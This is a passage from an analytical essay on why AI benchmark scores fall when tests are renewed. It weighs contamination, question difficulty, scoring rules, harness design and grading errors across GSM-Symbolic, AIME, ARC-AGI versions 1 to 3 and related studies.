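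Changing only the names made little difference, but changing the numbers lowered scores more. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models were imitating reasoning from their training data, and mentioned contamination as one possible explanation for the falls. There are at least three others.

One possible explanation for a fall is luck. Each original score comes from only 100 questions, so a score of 87% could easily be off by 6 or 7 points. The paper's significance test treats that score as exact. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, uses the study as a case study in statistics, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the post's assumptions.

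A fall can also come from harder arithmetic. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight had a significant change in score. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range of numbers hadn't increased much. Once Długosz and colleagues allowed for the larger numbers, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Phi-2's score did not fall significantly when it could write a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself.

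The third is the prompt. For five of the eight models, the effect disappeared under all four alternative prompts that Długosz and colleagues tried. In the end, they could find no explanation except patterns learned in training for just two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B. These models had lost 8 and 6 points in the original study, close to the largest gaps on GSM1k.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also reported much bigger falls in a different experiment, where they added a remark meant to be irrelevant, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. GPT-4o dropped to 63.1%, and one small model lost more than 65 points. The new problems aren't matched to the old ones, because the remark changes the problem and a reader might reasonably think it matters.

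*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions were never released, so Claude wrote 945 new ones, and scores fell much as they had in the original test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged that the added remark was irrelevant in only 117 of the questions. On those, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. An AI judge may favor questions that AI models find clear, and 117 questions are too few to rule out a fall of several points. Even so, most of the original fall probably came from ambiguous questions.

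### Old and new competition problems

Rebuilding a test is slow and expensive. A cheaper method is to compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. The later problems can't have been in the data, although older problems like them may have been.

Mathematics competitions suit this method because they set new problems every year. *MathArena* (2025) compares models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition for strong school students. Many models scored higher on the 2024 problems, often by 10 to 20 points, which the researchers took as a sign of contamination.

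The gap could also mean that the 2025 problems were harder. There are only 30 AIME problems a year, so three unusually hard ones could lower every model's score by 10 percentage points. Seeing the same gap in many models doesn't rule this out, since they all answered the same questions.

Comparing models with different training cutoffs would help. Suppose models trained before either edition came out score 10 points lower on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, and models trained between the two editions score 15 points lower. Only the extra 5 points can then be due to having seen the 2024 problems. Without such a comparison, the gap of 10 to 20 points is better treated as an upper limit on inflation than as an estimate.

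*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) shows how misleading the raw gap between old and new scores can be. A reasoning model with a July 2024 cutoff solved 58.5% of the AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of those from 2025, a fall of 22 points. The scores differed mainly because the model reached an answer on 62.0% of the older problems but only 36.7% of the newer ones. Every answer it reached on the newer problems was correct.

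When the model failed to finish, it still got 6.6% of the older problems right, but none of the newer ones. The researchers think it had partly memorised some of the old answers. These correct answers add only about 2.5 points to its score on the older problems, a small part of the 22-point gap. Memorisation may have contributed more, because a model that half remembers a problem may also finish it sooner. But the newer problems may simply have been harder, and with just 30 of them the size of the gap is very uncertain.

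### Coding tests that keep changing

*SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a coding benchmark that collects fresh tasks automatically and runs every model with the same simple harness and prompts. This makes it a fairer comparison between models than a table of scores that developers report themselves.

SWE-rebench is less useful for measuring how much an older score was inflated. A developer may have used a much better harness to get its published result on SWE-bench Verified, which has known contamination, so a lower score on SWE-rebench could come from the harness rather than the fresh tasks. To separate the two, someone would have to run the old tasks in the SWE-rebench harness as well, and check that the new tasks are equally hard.

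Constantly renewing a benchmark also removes the fixed baseline that makes scores comparable over time, as Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*. If this month's tasks are harder than last month's, a model that has improved may appear not to have.

### Is a decline after the cutoff a reliable sign?

A fall does not by itself show that the old score was inflated, according to Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) in *Test of Time*. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to write 1,643 multi-step questions based on mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025, and gave them to eight models whose cutoffs fell within that period. If reading the papers had helped the models, they should have done worse on questions from the later papers. Instead they did 2.2 points better on average, perhaps because the later papers led to easier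 questions.

The researchers then blanked out terms in the abstracts of some of the same papers and asked three of the models to fill them in. This time scores did fall after the cutoff, by 0.7 points for o4-mini, 1.5 for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 2.3 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On a similar test with an earlier set of mathematics papers, the scores of three older models fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

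They found the same effect in LiveCodeBench. Its makers had reported that GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on problems released after the models' training cutoffs. When they used o4-mini to reword 400 of the problems without changing the solutions, there was no longer a clear decline.

To find out why, the researchers took 40 papers known to be in the training data of an open model, OLMo 2, and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked as the most influential document for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. Rewriting a question apparently makes it much harder for a model to draw on text it was trained on.

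So a steady score doesn't prove that the source was absent from the training data. This matters more to someone auditing that data than to a forecaster, because a score isn't inflated if training on the source didn't raise it.

A score can also fall when the old one wasn't inflated. In another experiment in *Test of Time*, GPT-4o-mini did 7.6 points worse on questions about news events from after its cutoff, and still 5 points worse after rewording. A model knows less about events after its training data ends, so it can do worse on them whether or not its earlier score was inflated.

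### What a stale test can still measure

Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, calls a test fresh if the model's training process had no access to it, and stale if the process may have had access. He studies mathematically when an evaluator who has only a stale test can still work out how accurate a model is.

He answers that this works only when a few questions make up most of what the model will be asked in use. For any number t, let a(t) be the share of use that falls outside the t most common questions. The faster a(t) shrinks as t grows, the fewer test questions an evaluator needs. A transport company's chatbot, for example, will be asked "How much is a monthly pass?" again and again. It makes no difference whether the chatbot memorised the answer, and removing that question to avoid contamination would make the test worse.

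School mathematics is different because the supply of possible problems is practically endless. A model could memorise every problem in a stale test and score the same as a model with real skill, yet fail on all other problems. Talwar's negative result covers any model, including one that only memorises. GSM1k showed that real models are rarely that extreme, but we can't tell from the stale score alone how close a model comes to pure memorisation.

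Asking further questions can help show whether a model has memorised an answer. For example, to test a program that is supposed to compute a linear function, an evaluator can pick a random number r and compare the program's answer for x with its answer for x + r minus its answer for r. If the program has only memorised the answer for x, the two results will probably differ. Changing the numbers in a school mathematics problem applies the same idea more loosely.

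Talwar also notes that a stale test can rank models well while misjudging how good they are, as ImageNet did.

### How large the inflation has been

| Test | Models | Date | Fall in points | What the fall identifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 images | Image classifiers | 2019 | 3 to 15 | Probably harder images |
| New ImageNet images | Image classifiers | 2019 | 11 to 14 | Mostly harder images; about 4 points unexplained |
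| GSM1k | Language models up to mid-2024 | 2024 | About 0 to 8 | Inflation, with little or none at the frontier |
| GSM-Symbolic, new names and numbers | GPT-4o and o1-preview | 2024 | 0.1 and 3.3 | Nothing clear; small enough to be luck |
| GSM-Symbolic, new names and numbers | Small open models | 2024 | Up to about 12 | A mix of inflation, larger numbers, prompt format and luck |
| AIME 2024 against 2025 | Many language models | 2025 | Often 10 to 20 | Inflation and difficulty together |
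| Blanked-out abstracts, before and after cutoff | Six language models | 2025 | 0.7 to 5.3 | Recall of wording, or less knowledge of recent work |

Where researchers checked the difficulty carefully, inflation ranged from about zero to 8 points, and the strongest models were at the low end. Looser comparisons show falls of up to about 20 points, but an unknown part of those falls comes from added difficulty.

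None of the tests in the table covers the leading models of late 2026. The nearest evidence is in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, which reports that two recent models lost 13 and 16 points on altered coding tasks, though the alterations may have made some of the tasks harder. Inflation may therefore be larger now than it was in 2024, at least in coding.

Even the largest of these figures is far too small to explain a score collapse. If a model falls from 92% on the old version to 2% on the new one, it drops about 6.3 logits. If 8 points of the old score were inflation, the clean score would be 84%, which is 0.8 logits lower, so inflation would explain about an eighth of the drop. With 20 points of inflation, the clean score would be 72%, or 1.5 logits lower, which would explain less than a quarter. Inflation could explain the whole drop only if the model scored about 2% on fresh tasks made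 the same way as the old ones, and no matched test has found anything close to that.

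## What happened when ARC-AGI was replaced twice?

The best ARC-AGI scores fell sharply when new versions replaced old ones in spring 2025 and March 2026, and both times models were back above 90% within a year and a half. The ARC Prize Foundation kept its official test tasks private throughout, so models probably didn't get their high scores on the old versions by memorising answers. It is harder to rule out that practice on similar puzzles raised those scores.

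### Five years on grid puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells on a side, and has its own hidden rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an easy task, the rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow. People need about 30 seconds per task. The tasks are meant to require only ideas that everyone has, such as symmetry or the difference between inside and outside.

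For years, language models could solve hardly any of these puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Specialised programs did much better. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 53.5% in the 2024 contest, from a method that keeps training the model on each new puzzle's examples during the test.

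In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. The first run cost $26 a task and the second $4,560, while a person could be hired to solve a task for roughly $5. ARC Prize called the result a genuine breakthrough. It argued that a bigger GPT-4 could never have done this, and that o3 succeeded because it searches through possible lines of reasoning before it answers. That explanation has held up fairly well, since models without such reasoning still did poorly on the benchmark in March 2026.

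### The harder puzzles of 2025

ARC-AGI-2 followed on 24 March 2025. It kept the grids, but its puzzles combine several rules or use symbols whose meaning the test-taker has to discover. A puzzle might include a small key that gives one colour to shapes with one hole and another to shapes with two. The test-taker has to notice that this is a key, count the holes and recolour the shapes. The foundation tried the tasks on more than 400 untrained people, who took about 300 seconds on average.

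The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a drop of 50 points. An earlier version, previewed in December 2024, scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 after OpenAI trained it on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. A chart that drops from 87.5% to 3% therefore compares two different systems and overstates the drop by about 35 points.

ARC Prize, which designed the benchmark, expected the fall. In December 2024, it wrote that the new version might cut o3's score to under 30% even with heavy computing, while a smart person would still get over 95%. It concluded only that people could still write tasks that were easy for humans and hard for AI without using expert knowledge. Later events have not contradicted this. The Effective Altruism Forum post made a much stronger prediction, that there would be little progress within two years, and it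 was wrong well before the two years were up.

By December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 a task. ARC Prize (2025) reports that the company Poetiq got 54%, at about $30 a task, by having Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its own answers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on its own. In March 2026, The Decoder described both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as effectively saturated. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

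Scores in the foundation's yearly contest took longer to catch up. Entries run without internet access, so contestants can't use commercial models such as GPT or Claude. Contestants also have to publish their code to win a prize. The 2025 winner, a team from Nvidia, scored 24.03% with a small model at about $0.20 a task. ARC Prize judged at the time that engineering was the main obstacle to higher accuracy, but that reaching the same accuracy at low cost would take new science and ideas.

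A year later, Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, won with a score of 91.25%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, according to results the foundation announced on 4 December. The winning programs may well contain new ideas, but if so, the field found them within twelve months, much sooner than most readers of the 2025 verdict would have guessed.

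### Did practice on similar puzzles inflate the scores?

ARC Prize believes that models have overfitted to the first two versions of ARC-AGI by training on very similar puzzles, and it cites Gemini 3's unprompted use of ARC's colour codes as evidence. But those codes have been public for years, so a model could have picked them up from ordinary web text. ARC Prize said it couldn't tell whether the overfitting was deliberate or exactly how much it had helped.

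The o3 preview's scores from December 2024 give a limited check on whether it had memorised the public tasks. It scored 82.8% on 400 public tasks and 75.7% on 100 private ones, or 91.5% and 87.5% with more computing power. With only 100 private tasks, a 7-point gap could easily be due to chance, so it isn't clear evidence of memorisation. Like a matched fresh test, this comparison also can't detect practice on similar puzzles.

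The strongest evidence that practice can raise scores comes from tiny specialised models. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, while leading language models have many billions. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, well above GPT-4o, and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, above o3. According to Faisal, a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard by December 2026. These models can't hold a conversation or write a program, so a good score on grid puzzles is weak evidence of general ability unless forecasters know something about how the model achieved it.

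In 2025, the Nvidia team openly trained its model on computer-generated puzzles and still scored lower than Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model. The comparison is a little unfair to the contestants, who had about a tenth as much to spend on each task. Even so, it suggests that practice alone was not enough and that general reasoning contributed a good deal to the recovery.

On the logit scale, the released o3's scores of 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2 are 3.6 units apart, while those of Claude Opus 5 are 1.4 apart. If both tests had the same slope, the gap should have stayed constant unless something gave newer models extra help on ARC-AGI-2. The narrowing could therefore mean that newer models had practised for ARC-AGI-2 in particular, but it would also appear if the slope of ARC-AGI-2 were about 1.6 times as steep as that of ARC-AGI-1. Lewis found roughly that difference between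 newer and older benchmarks in general. A few faulty tasks on ARC-AGI-1 would narrow the gap too, because they hold down scores near the ceiling.

Training on puzzles similar to those in the benchmark probably raised scores on both versions, by an amount that nobody outside the AI companies can estimate. This matters most to forecasters when the next version changes the format, because practice on grid puzzles may help little with anything else.

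### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 made that change on 25 March 2026. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. In one game, the player has to discover that one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to copy a pattern shown in the corner. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. People who finished a game typically took about eight minutes.

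The foundation also tried to make training on lookalike tasks less useful. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones. The developers checked for novelty by writing programs to solve the games. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

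At launch, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. The 100% therefore means that some people could beat each game, although a typical person could not beat them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in making the human score look lower, but even 48% was far above any model at launch.

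The AI figure also varies between sources. The April version of *ARC-AGI-3* lists Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at release, at 0.50% and GPT-5.4 at 0.20%. A copy of an early leaderboard, posted on Elektrine, instead has GPT-5.4 in the lead with 0.3% and Opus 4.6 at 0.2%. The 0.26% in the announcement is therefore probably GPT-5.4's original score.

The most likely reason for the difference is that the foundation adopted a more lenient human baseline in April. That could have raised Opus's score, but it can't explain why GPT-5.4's fell, because an easier human standard never lowers a model's score. The foundation may also have rerun some of the models. Forecasters can ignore the discrepancy, since all of these scores are at the bottom of the scale.

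### From under 1% to 100%

Scores barely moved for two months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both still scored under 0.5% at the start of May, and Backlist's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the record at 1.5% on 1 June. The record then rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. In the table below, the provider's harness is the one that preserves hidden reasoning between moves.

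| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| By 4 December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| By 4 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
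| By 4 December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

Faisal reports that the research group Tufa Labs won the offline contest on ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 72.56%. The best commercial models score about the same on the standard harness, although the contest uses a different set of hidden games. No team met the conditions for the $700,000 grand prize.

### How people read the near-zero scores

At the launch, ARC Prize took the low scores to mean that models could follow instructions but could not yet work out for themselves what to do in a setting they had never seen. The Decoder reported the creators' view that the results showed how far AI was from human-like adaptability. That was a fair description of the models of March 2026 playing under those conditions, but a poor guide to how long the gap would last, because a model had nearly closed it by September.

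On 1 May, ARC Prize published a more detailed diagnosis, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, based on 160 recorded games. Most often, a model identified what a key did but never worked out how to use it to solve the game. In the bucket game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth move that one key turned the bucket and another dipped it, but it never combined them to copy the pattern. Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about matching keys as the arcade game Breakout.

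Sometimes a model won a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 moves despite misunderstanding what clicking did. The next level required the correct rule, and the model never recovered.

ARC Prize thought these replays could show whether a model's reasoning was likely to generalise, and said the games required something closer to real intelligence. Its description of the errors was probably accurate, since people checked the findings by hand after AI tools had searched the logs. But four months later, GPT-6 Astra was doing what the spring models had failed to do. It kept notes in a compact code of its own, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. A list of a model's mistakes is evidently little help in predicting how hard they will be to fix.

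The sceptical commentary in July went out of date even faster. On 9 July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that model's 7.8% "scandalous" and presented the benchmark as a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new problems, which AI struggles with. Fifteen days later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The article had a point about GPT-5.6, which was very good at some things and very bad at this one, but it would be a mistake to treat that unevenness as a lasting feature of AI.

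OpenAI blamed the low score on the harness, which threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. Astra's two results in September suggest that this explains part of the low score. It can't explain all of it, because the best score on the standard harness also rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September. Newer models had become much better at playing while relying only on their notes.

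### The prediction about action efficiency

The designers had thought that even an AI that managed to finish a game might still need far more moves than a person, because it would have to explore so much more. The scoring therefore penalises wasted moves heavily.

In September, ARC Prize reported that the hypothesis had failed for frontier models. With OpenAI's own harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. This is a demanding comparison, because the median covers only people who completed the level. Brute-force search programs still waste moves, as the designers had predicted. Frontier models may fail to understand a game at all, but once they understand it, they usually play about as efficiently as people.

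However, Astra was efficient only in the number of actions it took. *ARC-AGI-3* defines intelligence as efficiency and mentions time, computing, data and risk as resources, but it reduces them all to a count of actions. Thinking longer between actions doesn't lower a model's score. Astra's run at maximum effort cost $17,332 for 55 hidden games, or about $315 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. By that measure people were around 25 times cheaper, although most of their fee was for their time and willingness to take part.

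The designers were wrong about moves, but a large gap in cost remained. A forecaster can't tell from the headline score when AI will be cheaper than people at this kind of task.

### What the recovery shows about general ability

GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to have scored 99.9% by memorising the hidden games. Their mechanics are mostly absent from the public games, and although testing commercial models carries a small risk of leaking the hidden ones, there is no sign that this happened. The model had to work out new rules by experimenting, and it needed fewer moves than people did. This is real learning in an unfamiliar setting, at least within the range of games that the foundation builds.

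The contest gives some further evidence of general improvement. In June the leading entry from Tufa Labs ran on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model much smaller than the commercial leaders. According to ARC Prize (2026), the team said that its gains came from better underlying models and from letting the model see images, and that hand-made tools made it play worse. If so, skill at these games improves as models get better in general, without much human guidance.

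But a developer could also have trained a model on thousands of games it made itself. The 25 public games show the format, and each game shows when the player has won a level, so software can check the results. The foundation says it tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard. It can refuse a harness full of ARC strategies, but it cannot inspect a company's training data. The jump from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months could have come from either a general advance or training on similar games.

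Some of the ability seems to have existed already while scores were low. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 had completed Pokémon FireRed and beaten a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. These examples come from the model's own developer, and both games belong to well-known series, so they are weaker evidence than success on ARC's hidden games would be. Still, GPT-5.6 was probably better at learning new games than a score of 7.8% suggested. If so, the recovery in scores exaggerates how much models improved.

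ARC Prize called Astra a step change in frontier models' abilities but declined to call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also explained that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most real-world situations. These are good reasons not to infer general intelligence from success at the games, however a model was trained. For the same reasons, losing at them in March didn't show that a model lacked general intelligence.

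According to Faisal, the foundation argued in December that the skills needed for ARC-AGI-3, such as planning and choosing goals, were also behind recent mathematical results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. That is plausible, but performance on the benchmark and in mathematics could have improved separately, since developers can also check proofs automatically and train on the results.

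Chollet's criterion for AGI is that people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas. Many people may also find such tasks hard, so a near-zero AI score at launch would be weaker evidence of a gap between AI and ordinary people than the low scores on earlier versions were.

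## How much of a low launch score comes from the test itself?

At launch, the best models scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 and 13.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. Part of each low score reflects things the models couldn't do. The rest comes from the makers' decisions about how to score, which harness to use and which tasks to include.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. Under the current rules, which ARC Prize explains in its documentation, the score for one completed level is:

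level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here a is the model's number of actions and h is the human baseline, the median among the testers who finished that level. A model gets nothing for a level it doesn't finish. The limit of 1.15 stops a model that finds one shortcut from making up for poor play elsewhere. (The equation printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the limit as well, which would allow 132%, but its text and the documentation both give 115%.)

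Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, where S₁ is the score for the first level, S₂ for the second and so on:

game score = (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

A model's score on a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed, and its final score is the average over all games. To save money, the foundation also ends a run once the model has used five times as many actions on a level as humans did.

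| Result in a five-level game | Official score | Share of levels completed |
|---|---|---|
| All five levels, human number of actions | 100% | 100% |
| All five levels, twice as many actions | 25% | 100% |
| All five levels, three times as many | 11% | 100% |
| All five levels, five times as many | 4% | 100% |
| First four levels, human number of actions | 66.7% | 80% |
| First level only, human number of actions | 6.7% | 20% |
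| First level only, three times as many | 0.7% | 20% |

The paper's example has five levels, but the public games have six to ten, so their first levels are worth even less, from 4.8% in a six-level game to 1.8% in a ten-level game.

The rule also affects how a recovery looks on a chart. For a model that takes more actions than people, halving the number of actions quadruples the score. If successive models finished every level with four times, twice and then exactly the human number of actions, their scores would be 6%, 25% and 100%. The share of levels completed would be 100% for all three.

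ARC Prize squares the ratio because it thought a model that needs twice as many actions as a person shouldn't get half marks. It gives little weight to the first levels because a player can sometimes win them by luck. Both choices make sense if the aim is to recognise human-level play, but they make the test poor at separating weak models. momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, complained that the rule comes close to measuring only whether a model matches the best humans, and called the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking". That criticism goes too far, because the rule can't explain most of the gap.

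The five-times cut-off limits how much the efficiency rule could have lowered the score of Opus 4.6, the best model at launch. Any level it finished took at most five times the human number of actions, so it earned at least 1/25 of that level's full value. If the foundation had given full credit for every finished level, Opus's score could have been at most 25 times as high, or 12.5%. An unweighted count of levels might have been higher still, since the early levels carry so little weight. A score of 12.5% would have been clearly above zero, but still far below scores on the previous version.

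The rule lowers people's scores much less than models' scores, because people set the baseline. In the records ARC Prize released for the 25 public games, testers finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. That is close to OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester under the official rule. Everyone who tried one of the games finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another.

Small changes to the scoring rule can matter a lot when scores are near zero. The foundation estimated that its April changes, including the more lenient human baseline, raised scores by half a percentage point for both people and AI. That is negligible for a person scoring 48%, but it is as large as Opus 4.6's entire score.

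### Right answers that a grader rejects

A low score can also come from faulty marking. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked the answers that six physics benchmarks had counted as wrong. On one of them, PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol had failed 56 questions on every attempt. The physicists blamed the grading program for 40 of these failures, the questions themselves for 13 and the model for only 3. In one case, the program gave the model no credit for answering P/(3√6) for the tension in a rope, although the official answer, √6P/18, is the same quantity.

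The discrepancy was also large on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. The published score for GPT-5.6 Sol was 32.3% on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues got 82.6% on the 56 they reviewed, before changing the wording of any question. Even if the model had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% overall. The official answers are secret, so the physicists worked out their own. They also let the model use tools. Stricter grading, wrong official answers or different tools could each explain part of the difference. In any case, a forecaster who took 32% as a measure of the model's ability in physics would have greatly underestimated it.

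### What the harness throws away

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 came from the harness. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn, and in a long game it eventually lost the record of its early moves.

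OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its past reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. Its score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI reports only a combined score for the two changes, so we can't tell which one mattered more. It also had an obvious interest in the result. But the effect was even larger in ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra, whose score at the highest reasoning setting rose from 62.7% to 98.6% when the harness kept the model's past reasoning.

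The results at other settings help explain why. With the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much it reasoned. With the other harness, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with reasoning switched off. In the standard harness, the model probably spent much of its extra reasoning rediscovering what it had already worked out. Astra did better on that harness with no private reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), possibly because without private reasoning it writes more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps.

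Better memory raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 25 points and Astra's by 36, so forecasters can't correct scores by adding a fixed amount. They also can't tell from these results how the models of March 2026 would have done with better memory, because a model that can't work out what a game is about may gain little from remembering its failed attempts.

The foundation's tests suggest that the effect also varies widely from game to game. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses after seeing only three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. A team at Duke University built one that lets a model run short programs to search its own history. This harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the score was 0% with or without it.

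*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that models could read the grids and send commands without trouble, which the 97.1% score clearly supports. It also concludes that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games, but its example is less convincing. The game with the 97.1% score wasn't one of the three that the researchers had seen, so their harness did carry over to it. The game where the harness failed is also one of the hardest for people, and only 2 of 14 testers finished it.

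### Which score should count?

ARC Prize wanted its official score to show how well a general-purpose model copes with something new. A score obtained with a harness full of ARC strategies would partly measure the ingenuity of the people who wrote the harness. The human testers at the foundation's testing centre had no briefing and no tools, and the foundation thought a future AGI shouldn't need them either. Giving every company's model the same minimal interface also makes the models easier to compare.

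OpenAI replied that no benchmark measures a model on its own, because someone always has to choose the settings. The two settings it had changed were ones it uses in its own products, and it had trained the model to work with them. Neither setting gives the model any knowledge of ARC's games. The comparison with people also supports OpenAI, because human testers remember what they were thinking one move ago.

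The standard harness lets a model write down anything for later use, so it also tests whether the model takes good notes, a skill that earlier models may not have needed. momom2 compared banning harnesses to banning step-by-step reasoning on the first ARC-AGI, and guessed that the games would be easy once developers trained models to organise their own work. That guess has held up fairly well, since Astra reached 62.7% using only its own notes.

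François Chollet eventually accepted much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark, but he allowed general settings that any customer can use. He conceded that letting companies use different settings could make comparisons less fair, but thought this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost. The foundation's testing policy now provides for two separately labelled scores, one for the standard harness and one for the company's own memory features.

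Publishing both scores was the right decision, because the standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions and the other is closer to what a customer would get. But people may compare one kind of score with the other. When Astra came out, many reports set its 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from OpenAI's harness and the second from the standard one. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out the error and admits that The Next Web, which published the article, had made it too. The mixed comparison shows a rise of 92 points. The rise was still 55 points on the standard harness alone, so the article's title is wrong to credit the harness and not the model.

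The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks what American pupils know, found an implausibly sharp fall in reading scores between 1984 and 1986, especially among 17-year-olds. The organisers had changed the procedures, including the arrangement and timing of the reading questions in the test booklets. In 1988 they gave the old and new versions to randomly chosen groups of pupils. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick analysed the results and concluded that the changes in procedure explained much of the fall. Beaton advised anyone who wants to measure change to keep the test the same.

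AI researchers can run this check more easily than NAEP could, because they can test the same model on both versions without the first test affecting the second. The foundation's two scores for Astra amount to such a check, but nobody published one in March 2026, when it would have helped most.

### Questions that models had already failed

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark whose questions were chosen partly because leading models got them wrong. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions on subjects from mathematics to classical ballet, and the best entries won prizes of up to $5,000. Before an expert could submit a question, software tested it on several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. Experts could submit a short-answer question only if every model got it wrong, but they could submit a multiple-choice question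 even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

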